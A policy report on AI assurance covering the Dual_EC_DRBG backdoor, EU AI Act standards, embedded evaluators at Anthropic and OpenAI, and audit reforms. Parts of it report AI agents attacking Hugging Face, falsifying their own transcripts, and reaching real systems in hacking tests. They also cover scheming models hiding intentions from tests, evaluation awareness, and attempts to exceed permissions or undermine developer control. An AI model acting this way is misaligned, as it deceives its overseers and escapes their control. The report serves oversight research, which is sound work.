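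The method uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. A computer can do this quickly, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It outputs all but 16 bits of the x-coordinate of *sQ*, then replaces *s* with the x-coordinate of *sP*.

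This is safe only if nobody knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Anyone who does can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, recover the point *sQ*, and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The x-coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next secret number, so the attacker can predict all its later output. Whoever chose the points could have picked *d* first and calculated *P* from it, and the standard didn't explain where the points had come from.

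Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They didn't claim that anyone had *d*. Other researchers had already found that the output was slightly biased, and the method was much slower than the alternatives. Users would have lost little if NIST had dropped it, since NIST recommended three other methods. NIST still kept it, including when it revised the standard in 2012.

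In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described the agency's efforts to weaken encryption standards. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in one of its standards, and it removed the generator the following year. Researchers had publicly shown six years earlier that the generator could contain a backdoor. In 2014, NIST's outside advisers concluded that it had depended too heavily on the NSA's expertise and recommended that it employ more cryptographers.

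Users of a security standard need to know that it has no back door, and NIST couldn't show them that, even though nobody has publicly proved that the NSA had *d*. The danger also didn't depend on what the NSA knew. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewalls, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced Juniper's *Q* with their own.

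NIST had the information it needed, because the critics' argument was a few lines long and any specialist could check it. But NIST had too little expertise of its own and no obligation to act on a serious objection. Paying customers didn't force a correction either, because they couldn't tell a predictable random number from an unpredictable one.

### The European AI standards

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission formally asked them for standards in May 2023 (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI standards process faces probe*, 2025), more than a year before the AI Act came into force in August 2024. The committee therefore began work on standards for a law whose text could still change. The Commission amended its request, M/593, in 2025.

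The original deadline was April 2025. That February, about a dozen officials read all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. The deadline moved to August 2025, and the committee missed that too.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the formal vote on any draft whose public enquiry had a positive result, and to leave any comments for the next version of the standard.

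The objection to the small group is that fewer people do the drafting, and those without time to follow a fast process will have less influence. Skipping the vote is a more serious problem, because CEN and CENELEC could publish a standard without correcting a fault that a consumer group found during the enquiry, and companies could rely on the faulty text until the next version. CEN and CENELEC answered some of these objections in advance, saying that the working groups would see each draft and could comment before the enquiry, that the enquiry would remain open to everyone, and that JTC 21 would start on the next version immediately after publication.

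The following month, the Commission proposed to postpone the duties that the standards were supposed to help companies meet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other help were available, and no later than a final date set for each group of systems. The resulting law uses only the final dates. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in products from 2 August 2028.

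That is a delay of sixteen months for the listed uses and a year for the products. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses €68 million to €204 million. The estimate doesn't include people who might have benefited from earlier protection, such as job applicants. The Commission didn't carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

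The first harmonised standard for the Act arrived in autumn 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission cited EN 18286, on quality management systems, in the Official Journal. Companies that implement the standard are now presumed to conform with Article 17. CEN and CENELEC were preparing to launch its public enquiry in October 2025, so getting from enquiry to citation took about a year.

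The committee finished its standard on procedures first. The Commission also requested standards on data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and companies are still waiting for harmonised standards on these. These subjects are closer than procedures to what a user experiences, and a committee can hardly write a standard for accuracy without deciding how to measure it.

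### Why were the standards late?

The short timetable explains much of the delay. The Commission's request gave CEN and CENELEC less than two years, about a third of the average time for a European standard. EN 18286 took roughly three and a half years from the request to its citation, which was very late by the Commission's timetable but quick for a European standard.

AI's novelty made the timetable harder to meet. The newsletter adamleonsmith notes that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established state of the art. A committee on electrical plugs can write down what good manufacturers already do, but for some of the Act's requirements nobody knows yet what good practice is. The newsletter also cites the standards organisations' limited resources and the difficulty of reaching consensus on one of the largest and most diverse committees in memory.

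But European standards for much older technology have also been late. The same newsletter reports that the revision of the main cement standard has been under way for more than a decade. Until the EU got harmonised cybersecurity standards for radio equipment in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan on paying an outside body to assess their products. These cases suggest the European process is slow even without the extra difficulty of AI.

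The Act also asks engineers to write standards that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that doing this through product-safety law might be a new challenge. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the consumer organisation BEUC, had already proposed that the EU should never use standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. A hiring tool, for example, might be equally accurate for men and women overall but wrongly reject a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. Engineers can measure both figures, but deciding which one should matter legally is a political choice. If BEUC is right, giving the committee more time or more experts wouldn't solve this part of the problem.

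There is also some evidence of weak management. The Commission found in early 2025 that the drafts didn't fit together well, which suggests that the groups writing them had coordinated poorly. It later urged CEN and CENELEC to address difficulties within JTC 21. The October 2025 measures provide a rough test because they reorganised the existing experts without adding new ones. If the small group finishes the six drafts quickly, poor organisation was probably a bigger obstacle than a shortage of experts. EN 18286 is not a useful test case, since its enquiry was already close when CEN and CENELEC announced the measures.

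Companies could also gain from slow drafting, particularly under the Commission's original proposal. Their legal duties would have started only after the standards or other tools were ready, and their own employees would have helped decide how soon that happened. The fixed dates in the final law removed this incentive. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, had asked for those dates, which gave its members certainty and the longest delay the proposal allowed. Other industry groups wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were in place.

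None of this shows that companies held up the drafts. Companies also wanted the standards, because showing compliance is harder and more expensive without them. The short timetable and the new subject matter are better explanations for the delay. Industry influence is more worrying as a cause of weak standards than of late ones, since a company can gain from a vague requirement whenever it is published.

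### Who sits on the committee?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to measure that influence in January 2025. It counted 143 members of JTC 21 and classified 55% as representing companies or consultancies. It also looked at the national bodies that send experts to the committee, and Euronews reports that people representing corporate interests made up 56% of the experts working on AI in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands.

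The group had to find out who employed the committee's members, because the committee's list shows only the national body that appointed each one. In August 2025, the Commission told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, although several officials attended the meetings and had access to the committee's online platform. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes must not reveal who attended or whom those people represent.

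The Commission answered with different figures, from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't examine them.

Both counts could be correct. On a hypothetical committee of 100 people, 44 work for companies, 12 are consultants, and 44 come from universities, governments and civil society. Companies have a 56% majority if the consultants count as corporate, but non-corporate members have that majority if the consultants describe themselves as independent. Either count would put a consultant who works mainly for Microsoft in the same category as one who works mainly for trade unions, so a useful classification would need a list of their clients.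 The questionnaire also covered only those who chose to answer.

A headcount is a poor measure of influence, because one expert who writes the first draft may have more effect than ten who comment on it. The Commission also reasonably argues that companies need to take part, since they have much of the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. An accuracy test written without anyone who builds AI systems might be impossible to run.

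Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, have consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 (Anjinho, 2025).

The Commission rejected the proposed rules. It argued that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone working for an AI provider. That is a good argument against excluding experts who have conflicts, but not against requiring them to disclose those conflicts. A Google engineer, for example, could take part with her employer listed next to her name. On disclosure, the Commission said only that it would need to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and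 CENELEC, which sell standards and restrict access to their working documents.

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the public interest required access to them. The Commission contends that this applies only once it has cited a standard, which is when the text acquires legal effect and mistakes become harder to correct. Outsiders can comment on the draft earlier, during the public enquiry, but the enquiry doesn't reveal who argued for a particular clause. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, notes that the court took no position on access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

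On 27 November 2026, fourteen months after the inquiry opened, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Anjinho wanted the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent. She made the Commission responsible for making sure the standards organisations do their part, even though it had told her that their structure and procedures were internal matters. She can't force the Commission to comply. More transparency would let outsiders check the competing membership counts, but it wouldn't by itself show whether the standards work.

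### How would the committee learn of a mistake?

Several channels exist for reporting a fault in a European AI standard, and they differ in who can use them and how quickly they work.

| Channel | Who can use it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national body | About three months, before publication |
| Commission assessment | The Commission | Before it cites the standard |
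| Formal objection | National governments and the European Parliament | After citation, when the Commission decides |
| Periodic review | CEN and CENELEC | Within five years |
| Serious-incident report | The provider of a high-risk system | Usually within 15 days of learning of the incident |

The enquiry and the assessment take place before companies use the standard under the law, so they can catch unclear wording or a missing requirement but provide little evidence about results. A formal objection can draw on evidence from real products, and the Commission can respond by restricting or withdrawing the citation. But a citizen who suffers harm has to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

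Incident reports are much faster, but they go to national authorities rather than to the committee that wrote the standard. In the worst case, the committee would consider an incident only at the next review, up to five years later, and then take the average six years to write a new version, for a total of eleven years. The committee could act much sooner, since it doesn't have to wait for the review and a small amendment needn't take as long as a new standard. JTC 21 has promised to start on new versions immediately, which would also help if it considers incidents as well as the comments left over from the enquiry.

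A report of one incident may not help the committee much. If a hiring tool discriminates, the company may have ignored the standard or followed a standard that was too weak, and someone has to find out which. Even from a hundred reports about companies that followed the standard, the committee couldn't tell how many incidents it had prevented. It could compare these companies with ones that met the law in some other way, but there may be few of those because the presumption of conformity gives nearly every company a reason to use the standard.

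Postponing the high-risk rules also delays this kind of learning. Companies can start using EN 18286 now, but many will probably wait until the law requires them to have a quality management system. Early adopters are likely to be unusually careful, so their results may make the standard look better than it is.

### Would four years be fast enough?

In October 2026, the Commission proposed cutting the average time for a European standard from about six years to four. Prompt Media reports that the proposal would set clearer deadlines, let other standards organisations contribute in urgent or very specialised areas, and make more use of technical specifications from outside the official system. It would also strengthen standards organisations' duties to involve small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities, and require them to be more transparent. The Parliament and the national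 governments still have to consider the proposal.

Counting from the request in May 2023, a four-year process would have delivered the AI Act's standards in May 2027, nine months after the original date for the high-risk rules. Companies would have had seven months before the new date, which is little time to redesign a product and prepare for an assessment. EN 18286 took less than the four-year target by this measure and still came too late for the original timetable. Lawmakers could avoid much of the problem by starting companies' compliance period only when a standard is ready, but that would again reward anyone who slows the drafting.

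A four-year process would reduce the longest time it could take to correct a mistake only from eleven years to nine, because the five-year wait for a review would stay the same. Shortening the review period for AI standards would take less work than speeding up drafting, since most of the work of a review is deciding whether anything needs to change.

Speed may conflict with the proposal's other aims. A consumer group with one AI expert can follow a slow committee more easily than one that meets every week, although a shorter process would cost it less overall. The duty to involve more people will help only if somebody pays for their time. More participants could also make consensus harder to reach and push the committee back towards vague wording.

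The Commission proposes letting companies use some interim results to show that they comply with the law before a standard is complete. This could give the committee evidence from real products while it is still writing the standard, which the present system almost never does. But if early users get legal protection without having to report their results, the EU will risk relying on an unfinished text and learn very little. Prompt Media's account of the proposal mentions no reporting duty.

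## Does placing evaluators inside AI companies help?

Standards committees and outside testers often lack evidence about what happens after they finish their work. For AI models, much of that evidence is on the developer's computers, in training records, logs of what AI agents did and incident reports. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, can look for it there. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, on very different terms.

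### Why test more than the finished model?

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model is a poor way to catch scheming. A scheming model can pass such a test only if it avoids obvious misbehaviour while its developer is watching and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. But the same model may have been clumsier or easier to understand halfway through training. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and someone who could test them might catch a bad tendency before further training hid it.

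A developer's own fixes can also hide a problem. If staff respond to every alarming passage in a model's written reasoning by training the model on nicer-sounding examples, they may teach it to hide its intentions. OpenAI says it tries to avoid this risk.

In the earlier example of 200 models, a test flagged 27, of which 8 were dangerous, and passed 173, of which 2 were dangerous. Suppose the developers retrain the 27 until they pass. Retraining makes 4 of the 8 dangerous models safe but only teaches the other 4 to pass the test. All 200 models now pass, and 6 are dangerous. Of the 27 retrained models, 4 are dangerous (15%), compared with 2 of the other 173 (1.2%). A retrained model is about thirteen times as likely to be dangerous, but an evaluator who sees only the final results can't tell which models were retrained. The developer's retraining records would show this.

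Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test checkpoints, inspect the training data, and review how the developer responded to warning signs. The data matter because a bad tendency is more worrying if training repeatedly rewarded it. Apollo expects these assessments to run alongside training, so they needn't delay a release.

Testing before release also comes too late to prevent harm from models still in internal use. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an internal test. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is another reason to give outside evaluators deeper access, as Apollo Research argued in May 2026.

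Apollo plans to do assessments for scheming during training itself, but it admits that it is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect then, and that nobody yet knows how to test for it properly even with perfect access. It also doubts that outsiders would save developers much money by finding ordinary faults, because developers know their own systems better and already have good reason to look for them. Outsiders are most useful for finding faults that the developer has little commercial reason to look for.

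### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was an early test of what outsiders can learn on a company's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, work on site. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, and they spent six days there in total.

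OpenAI limited the investigators to studying what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together between 26 June and 13 July. They could not investigate the root causes, earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, except the general terms of the arrangement. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

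This was much less than METR had asked for. In July it said a thorough investigation would need several things, including the ability to run every model involved and to interview staff, and could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The investigators couldn't run the model mainly responsible for the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it, including, it said, for its own researchers.

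The three evaluators worked for six days and received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so each would have had to read more than 70 a day. They relied heavily on AI agents to do the reading, and METR warned that these were often unreliable. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack, did most of this reading. In one case, an AI agent's summary did not make clear that the behaviour it described was malicious and deceptive. METR found no evidence that the AI had understated this on purpose, but the summary would still have misled an evaluator who had no time to check the original.

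METR also said that its judgement was under pressure, because it depends on good relations with companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It said this affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. METR had refused payment, but that couldn't remove the pressure, because the company could still decide whether to invite it again.

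Despite these limits, outsiders learned much from the investigation that they couldn't have learned by testing the models, including how hundreds of agents had divided the work and why they joined in. The return visits mattered because OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts after the investigators complained about gaps in an earlier draft.

### What the companies promised and what they signed

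On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match him. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its five conditions are:

- The evaluator is independent of the company, has no other significant business with it, and takes no payment that depends on the findings.
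- The company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time and to protect interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
- The company can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding doesn't depend on its goodwill.
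- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do similar work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Several signatories work for evaluators who would benefit from such terms, though they signed in a personal capacity.

The table compares the main arrangements of 2026. Details of the first come from a Reuters report carried by CNA, details of the second mostly from the French technology site Clubic, and details of the rest from announcements quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

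| Arrangement | People | Duration | Access | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | 2 | 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Broad summary only. OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the cuts |
| METR at Anthropic (October) | 6 | No end date reported | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | No approval needed. Anthropic can cut only material in categories fixed beforehand, and METR can object in public |
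| Apollo Research at OpenAI (November) | 6 | 4 months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two public reports. OpenAI can ask for cuts to protect confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI (November) | Not reported | Not reported | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Not reported |
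| Transluce at OpenAI (November) | Not reported | 6 weeks, with about 8 more planned for early 2027 | Selected models and staff, and OpenAI's own alignment tests with their results | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI (November) | Not reported | Not reported | The internal workings of models, and training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

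The pilot found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a summary. Withholding details of a weakness is reasonable, since an attacker could use them, but it is less clear why the evaluators couldn't disclose what kinds of information OpenAI had cut, as METR had been able to do in earlier work.

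METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to the Forum's conditions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and internal tools, and Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. Newer partners start with less access and less freedom to publish. SecureBio, for example, is on the lowest of three levels, where evaluators see what Anthropic chooses to show them and need its consent to publish.

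Accenture, Anthropic's other early partner, fits the conditions badly. Anthropic named the consulting firm as its first embedded evaluator in September and pays it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. The Forum's first condition rules out that kind of relationship. Anthropic thinks the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for embedded evaluation.

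OpenAI met one condition better than Anthropic had by October, since it admitted four organisations with different specialities at once. But the access falls well short of what Altman pledged. Thezvi notes that the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire's role looks more like contract research than an outside check, because its main audience is OpenAI's staff. The newsletter also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, but an evaluator has an obvious reason to please the company it assesses if that company might one day buy it.

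### Can six people check a whole company?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that evaluators with the access of an employee also have as much to read as one, and that a small team that also designs its own tests will leave a lot unread. Krell's firm sells security services, and he cites experience rather than data, but arithmetic supports his argument for rare events. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests in the summer of 2026 and found three cases in which a model had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. An evaluator who opened 500 of those runs at random would have had about a 1% chance of seeing any of the three, and would have needed to open about 29,000 for an even chance.

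An evaluator can narrow its search by having software flag suspicious runs or by asking employees whether they remember anything odd. Asking employees takes little effort and works even when the software hasn't been set up to detect the problem. A small team therefore depends heavily on talking freely with staff, and doubling its size might help less than letting it talk to anyone at the company.

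This makes OpenAI's rules about conversations more damaging than they may look. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an outside team and chooses which employees the team can speak to. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relays reporting by NPR, says an assessor who wants a substantive conversation with anyone else must involve management first. An employee with bad news may not want to give it in front of a manager. Apollo can also publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

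There is a fair case for requiring confirmation, because employees can be mistaken and a casual remark is poor evidence for a public accusation. OpenAI also says that the industry has no established rules for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects these relationships to deepen. The industry does lack such rules, but Altman's pledge didn't depend on them.

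OpenAI had also dismissed three employees in the autumn, saying they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't determine which account is right. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor, and Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak.

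### Trade secrets

AI companies worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a competitor. Some evaluators work for several developers at once, and Anthropic gives this as its reason for withholding details of model architecture. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its computers for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a company would want to know about the attack before sharing its training data.

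Apollo distinguishes secrets by how easily someone could take them out of a company. Training data are valuable mainly in bulk, so a company can keep them on its own machines, let evaluators work there, and limit how much data leaves. An idea for a better training method may be short enough to remember, and technical controls cannot stop an evaluator from leaving with it. Companies have to protect such ideas with confidentiality agreements, as they already do with financial auditors and with chip factories that also make their rivals' designs.

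Both companies use such protections. In the pilot, METR and Redwood used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. METR's team at Anthropic may not share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These measures restrict where information goes but let the evaluators investigate freely inside the company, whereas a list of approved contacts restricts what they can find out. OpenAI has some reason for caution, since an engineer could accidentally reveal a secret in conversation, but Anthropic faces the same risk and encourages its staff to talk. That suggests security doesn't require the list, at least for evaluators a company has worked with before.

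### Do resident bank examiners see more?

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangers in time. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners, refuse them entry or negotiate what they may look at.

Even with those powers, examiners can miss a lot. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades by a unit in London, although US regulators had dozens of examiners working at the bank. A Senate subcommittee concluded the following year that the bank had left the unit's figures out of some regular reports. It also found that the regulator had failed to follow up other reports showing that the unit had repeatedly broken its risk limits. More examiners might have helped with the second problem, but they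 would not have solved the first if they relied on what the bank chose to send.

Examiners may also come to share the bank's point of view. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. His 2009 report found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and one person he interviewed reported seeing this happen within three weeks. Such interviews show that insiders recognised the problem, but not how common it was or whether visiting examiners would have been tougher.

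A better comparison comes from smaller American banks that state and federal regulators examine in turn. The law sets the timetable, so banks can't choose which regulator examines them at a given time. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings each regulator gave the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks were also more likely to fail where state regulators were more lenient, so the federal examiners probably weren't just being harsh.

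The study doesn't test whether examiners grow lenient the longer they stay, because the whole agency changes at each turn. It does suggest that rotation can reveal leniency. Two regulators took turns judging the same bank, which let others see that one was lenient, although rotation didn't make that regulator strict. Simply limiting how long someone can stay may achieve much less. Gujarat's auditors had to leave a factory after three years, and they still filed false reports.

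Rotation also takes time away from evaluation. If a new evaluator needs six weeks to learn a company's systems, learning takes up about a third of a four-month posting. Replacing one or two members of a team at a time would preserve more knowledge than replacing everyone at once. A company could also have two organisations examine the same training run separately and publish where they disagree, as the Forum's letter recommends. OpenAI has four assessors but gave them different tasks, so their results will allow few such comparisons.

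### What can an embedded evaluator learn?

An evaluator inside the company can see some outcomes that never become public. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models reached during its faulty hacking tests didn't notice until Anthropic told them. Anyone relying on victims' reports would have counted those tests as harmless.

Company records also contain near misses, such as an agent that tried to get round a restriction and failed. An evaluator can check forecasts against these, as Williams and colleagues did with everyday misbehaviour. Suppose an evaluator predicts that a model will try to exceed its permissions in 1 in 1,000 coding tasks, and the company's logs show 40 attempts in 10,000 tasks. The evaluator can learn within weeks that the actual rate was four times its prediction. One of the claims Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models haven't tried to undermine their developer's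 control during internal use. Before it opens the records, Apollo could write down how often it expects to find such attempts, so that the assessment would also test its own judgement.

Checking logs of real work is valuable because they come from the settings people care about, and laboratory results generalize poorly. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to conclude much from test results beyond the specific settings tested.

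But the records contain only what the company's systems captured. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. If an evaluator checked a forecast against such records, a wrong forecast could look right because the model had falsified them. The pilot at OpenAI therefore served a second purpose, since testing the monitoring system shows how far its logs should be trusted.

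Even perfect logs would cover only what happens on the company's own systems. They would show that a user asked for attack code, but usually not whether the user attacked anyone or could have done so without help. If the company withheld a model because of an alarm, logs can't show whether the alarm was justified. They also provide little information about a model whose weights anyone can download and run elsewhere. Internal records that show no catastrophes are weak evidence of safety, as are thirty releases without one, because a catastrophe can be a serious risk and still be too rare to have happened yet.

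The embedded team may also be unable to share what it learns. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can risk displeasing a company, but it can't publish a lesson that the company is entitled to redact. Evaluators elsewhere can improve their tests only if they hear which earlier verdicts turned out to be wrong. A company could release that information with little risk to its secrets, since a list of predictions and outcomes needn't include details of how the model was built.

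## Which reforms would improve evaluators' incentives and feedback?

Each reform should be judged by the problem it would correct. Changing who pays evaluators addresses their incentives but gives them no feedback, and an evaluator with no reason to please anyone can still stay wrong for years if nobody finds out what happened after the verdict. A company could provide that feedback cheaply by publishing evaluators' predictions and the outcomes, but an evaluator whose next contract depends on that company may not want a public record of its mistakes.

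### Who should pay, and who should choose?

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors. In 2025 they estimated that a top company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit lasting several months costs $1 million or more, so a $10 million contribution could pay for up to ten.

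The fund lowers *g*, the gain from a false pass in the earlier condition for honesty (*qL* > *g*), because the developer can no longer reward a false pass with another contract. It doesn't change *q*, the chance of being caught. Gujarat's auditors became far more honest under a set of reforms that included central payment, but the experiment didn't test central payment alone.

A fund that pays for most AI evaluation would also make evaluators dependent on its managers, who may prefer alarming or reassuring results. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, should start the fund. Even if a non-profit ran it, the developers would probably have some say in which evaluators qualify for money, and they would still control access to their models.

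Assigning evaluators to developers at random is cheap, and it stops a developer from choosing the evaluator it expects to be most lenient. But AI evaluation is so specialised that a random draw could send an expert on hacking to assess a biological risk. A separate draw for each specialism would avoid this, although some specialisms might have only two or three evaluators.

Another approach is to hide the client's identity from evaluators. RAND, a research organisation, ran an experiment in which forensic experts didn't know whether the prosecution or the defence had hired them. AI evaluators usually know whose model they are testing, but the people who grade the model's answers don't need to know.

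Evaluators can also limit the share of their income that comes from each client. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the point where one client threatens its independence. An auditor that worked only for leading AI developers would need at least ten clients to stay within a 10% limit, or seven for 15%. Because so few companies build the most advanced models, auditors would need other work or a looser limit.

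A cooling-off period that stops auditors from joining a client for a year after the audit gives them less reason to impress its managers in the hope of a job. Applying one to recent employees who want to audit their former company shrinks the pool of experts, since many people who understand these models have worked for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no shares in the company. This is a sensible compromise, though a lead auditor who relies on a former employee's judgement may adopt that person's bias.

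### The four AI Assurance Levels

Better incentives don't help an auditor who sees too little of a company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about the system it examined but misleading about the company as a whole. For example, a developer's public chatbot may have good safeguards while its staff use a more powerful model with fewer restrictions. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels indicate how far an audit has ruled out such mistakes.

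| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between written policy and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months or longer | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training records, past incidents, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
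| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data, live monitoring, any relevant employee or decision | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

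Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Higher levels have stricter rules on independence. At level 3, someone other than the company must pay the auditor, and level 4 requires several teams that don't rely on each other's work. Brundage and colleagues also want certificates to lapse automatically when a model or its safeguards change materially, so that companies can't rely on an outdated verdict.

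The levels describe how thoroughly an auditor investigated, but not how often auditors at that level are right. More access probably reduces the number of missed problems, but nobody has measured by how much. An insurer choosing between a $500,000 audit and a $1 million one can't tell whether the extra money would halve that number or barely change it. Insurers also learn little from the levels about false alarms, which auditors might raise more often when they have more records to search.

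### An overseer for the auditors

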